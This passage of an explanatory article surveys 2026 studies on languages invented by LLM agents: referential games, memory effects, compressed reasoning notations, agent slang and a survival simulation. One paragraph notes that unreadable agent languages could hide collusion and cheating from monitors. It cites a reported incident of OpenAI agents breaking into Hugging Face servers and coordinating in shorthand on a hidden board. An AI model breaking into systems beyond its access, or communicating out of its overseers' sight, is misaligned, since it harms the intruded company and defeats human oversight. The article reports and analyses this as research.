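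The evidence about new partners is clearer. New agents actively learned an existing language just by seeing it in use. Agents on weaker models could learn it too, although they could not have invented one. The languages were therefore not limited to the agents that had negotiated them. However, the new agents had an advantage over an untrained neural network, because their training had already covered English and a very wide range of codes and abbreviations.

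Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see potential here for cumulative cultural evolution, in which a group builds up skills that its members would not have developed alone. Their claim that only humans had previously shown it is debatable, because structure has also accumulated in transmission chains of non-human primates. In classic simulations of iterated learning, a language gained structure because learners had to reconstruct what they had not heard. In GlossoGen, by contrast, strong models can plan the structure in advance, and weaker ones only need to learn it.

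People monitor agents partly by reading their messages, so a language people can't read raises a safety concern. Schmidt Sciences warns that such a language would make collusion and cheating harder to detect, and would prevent a person from taking over from an agent partway through a task. It cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and developed shorthands on a hidden message board.

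### What agents write down

Unlike the agents in GlossoGen, those in *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) could not discuss their conventions. The study varied what each agent could remember. A sender and a receiver saw the same four objects, and the sender had to identify one of them with two or three symbols. The objects came from a set of eight that differed in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). Each pair played 200 rounds and learned after each one which object had been the target. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model.

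All the agents could see the last 20 rounds, and most had some further memory. The table gives averages over three runs with 27 possible messages. Guessing would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time.

| Further memory | Success in rounds 1–50 | Success in rounds 151–200 | Final topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table of what had worked | 72% | 83% | 0.00 |
| None | 40% | 66% | 0.35 |
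| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 55% | 65% | 0.00 |
| Private list with ten entries | 39% | 53% | 0.18 |
| The same list and a general note | 50% | 46% | 0.12 |

The most successful agents had a public table, which the game compiled from successful rounds. They looked up messages in it, and their language developed almost no structure. In general, both agents treated the language as a list of whole messages.

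Agents could write a grammar in the general note, such as a rule that the first symbol stands for colour, but they never did. By about round 30, the note had settled into reminders to reuse messages that worked, which was already in their instructions.

The agents had little need to write a grammar, because eight objects fit easily into a list with ten entries. The object descriptions gave colour, shape and size in English, but agents can inherit an understanding of these features without using them in their messages.

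#### How much the context hides

The receiver could often succeed without a precise message, because only four of the eight objects were present. Suppose the messages give colour and shape but not size. Each object then shares its message with one other, which has a 3 in 7 chance of being among the three distractors. When it is, the receiver guesses between the two, so the overall success rate is

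1 − (3/7)(1/2) = 11/14,

or 79 per cent. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows below.

| Features in the message | Objects that share each message | Success with perfect understanding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 25% |
| Colour only | 4 | 49% |
| Colour and shape | 2 | 79% |
| Colour, shape and size | 1 | 100% |

A pair can therefore succeed in nearly four fifths of rounds without ever mentioning size. Among the agents with no further memory, three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object, so the receiver relied heavily on the four candidates to work out which one the sender meant.

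One sender did write down a compositional rule. In its notebook, it assigned separate symbols to red, blue, circle, square and small, and noted that it should give colour and shape first and mention size only if necessary. The receiver still kept a list of whole messages, yet the pair succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Because the receiver hadn't learned the language as a set of reusable parts, it might not have understood a new combination.

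#### Spare messages and changing conventions

Talebirad and colleagues also varied the number of possible messages. Even a channel with exactly eight messages for eight objects doesn't favour a code in which each position stands for one feature, because many holistic codes would work equally well.

It also makes errors hard to repair. If two objects end up with the same message, the sender has to find the one unused message and the receiver has to detect the change. With 25 messages, the sender has plenty of spares. If the sender chose a message at random for each object, the chance of every object getting a different message would be 29 per cent with 25 messages, but only 0.2 per cent with eight.

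In the experiment, agents with a notebook succeeded 54 per cent of the time with eight messages and 87 per cent with 25. With eight messages, runs were either fairly successful or poor, with few in between, and an early mix-up usually lasted to the end. Agents without a notebook did equally badly with eight messages and reached 75 per cent with 25. Their success rate fell to 58 per cent with 64 messages, perhaps because they lost track of so many codes, although three runs were too few to rule out chance.

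In single runs with 64 messages, doubling the visible history from 20 to 40 rounds didn't help agents without a notebook, which stayed at about 50 per cent. An agent with a notebook reached 94 per cent with only ten rounds visible. It could keep a convention even when the round that produced the convention was no longer visible.

The sender rewrote the notebook every round and sometimes gave an old message to a different object, which made the receiver's experience useless. Talebirad and colleagues call this convention drift and think it may explain why success with 27 messages fell from 77 per cent in rounds 101–150 to 65 per cent in the last 50. In the private list, by contrast, entries stayed until the agent replaced them, so contradictions built up.

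The same two agents worked with the same eight objects throughout, and each object was the target about 25 times on average. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can agree on a shorthand for a small, fixed set of objects, but not whether that shorthand extends to new objects or new partners. A stronger model or a chance to confer might also have produced more structure, since GlossoGen's agents needed both to develop a language.

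### Shorter reasoning and longer lives

A notation for reasoning has to work on new questions, unlike a code for eight objects, which can be a list. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several agents invented compact notations for working through problems. The method kept those that led to correct answers with fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. On several reasoning benchmarks, the agents used about a third to a sixth as many tokens as with ordinary step-by-step explanations and were about as accurate.

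This is better evidence of a reusable language than success on a fixed list, because benchmark questions differ from one another. But the agents had several notations, and another model decided whether to use one, combine several or spend more steps on a hard question. Correct answers also don't show whether a new partner could learn the notations, or whether they would be useful outside the kinds of problem that shaped them.

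Agents may also drift from ordinary English even when they have plenty of time and tokens. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, describes a study in which linguists observed agents in a virtual city. The agents tended to develop slang and jargon. One Anthropic agent, for example, wrote of a "paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This tendency was weaker when agents from different language models took part.

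The sentence is strange, but its grammar is ordinary English, so the agents had changed what they said without replacing the system that let them say new things. The smaller effect in mixed groups suggests that unfamiliar partners help keep a language general, perhaps because agents with the same model share associations that others would miss. But the comparison measured only how much slang appeared, not how well a newcomer understood it.

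*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes closest to the open-ended world in the original argument. Its agents live on a grid where food is scarce and lives are short. They can move, trade energy, talk, reproduce and write texts that remain after they die, which later agents can read and build on. The researchers report cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government and families of texts that developed from earlier ones.

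These agents face changing situations, and new agents keep arriving, but the newcomers can already read, so they don't have to reconstruct a language from a few examples. The simulation therefore shows how knowledge can accumulate in a language that agents inherit. The researchers studied norms and texts, not whether messages worked for new meanings or new partners. Scarce food is also a different pressure from scarce time to talk. An agent short of food may need better plans, but it can make them in English unless long messages put it at a disadvantage.
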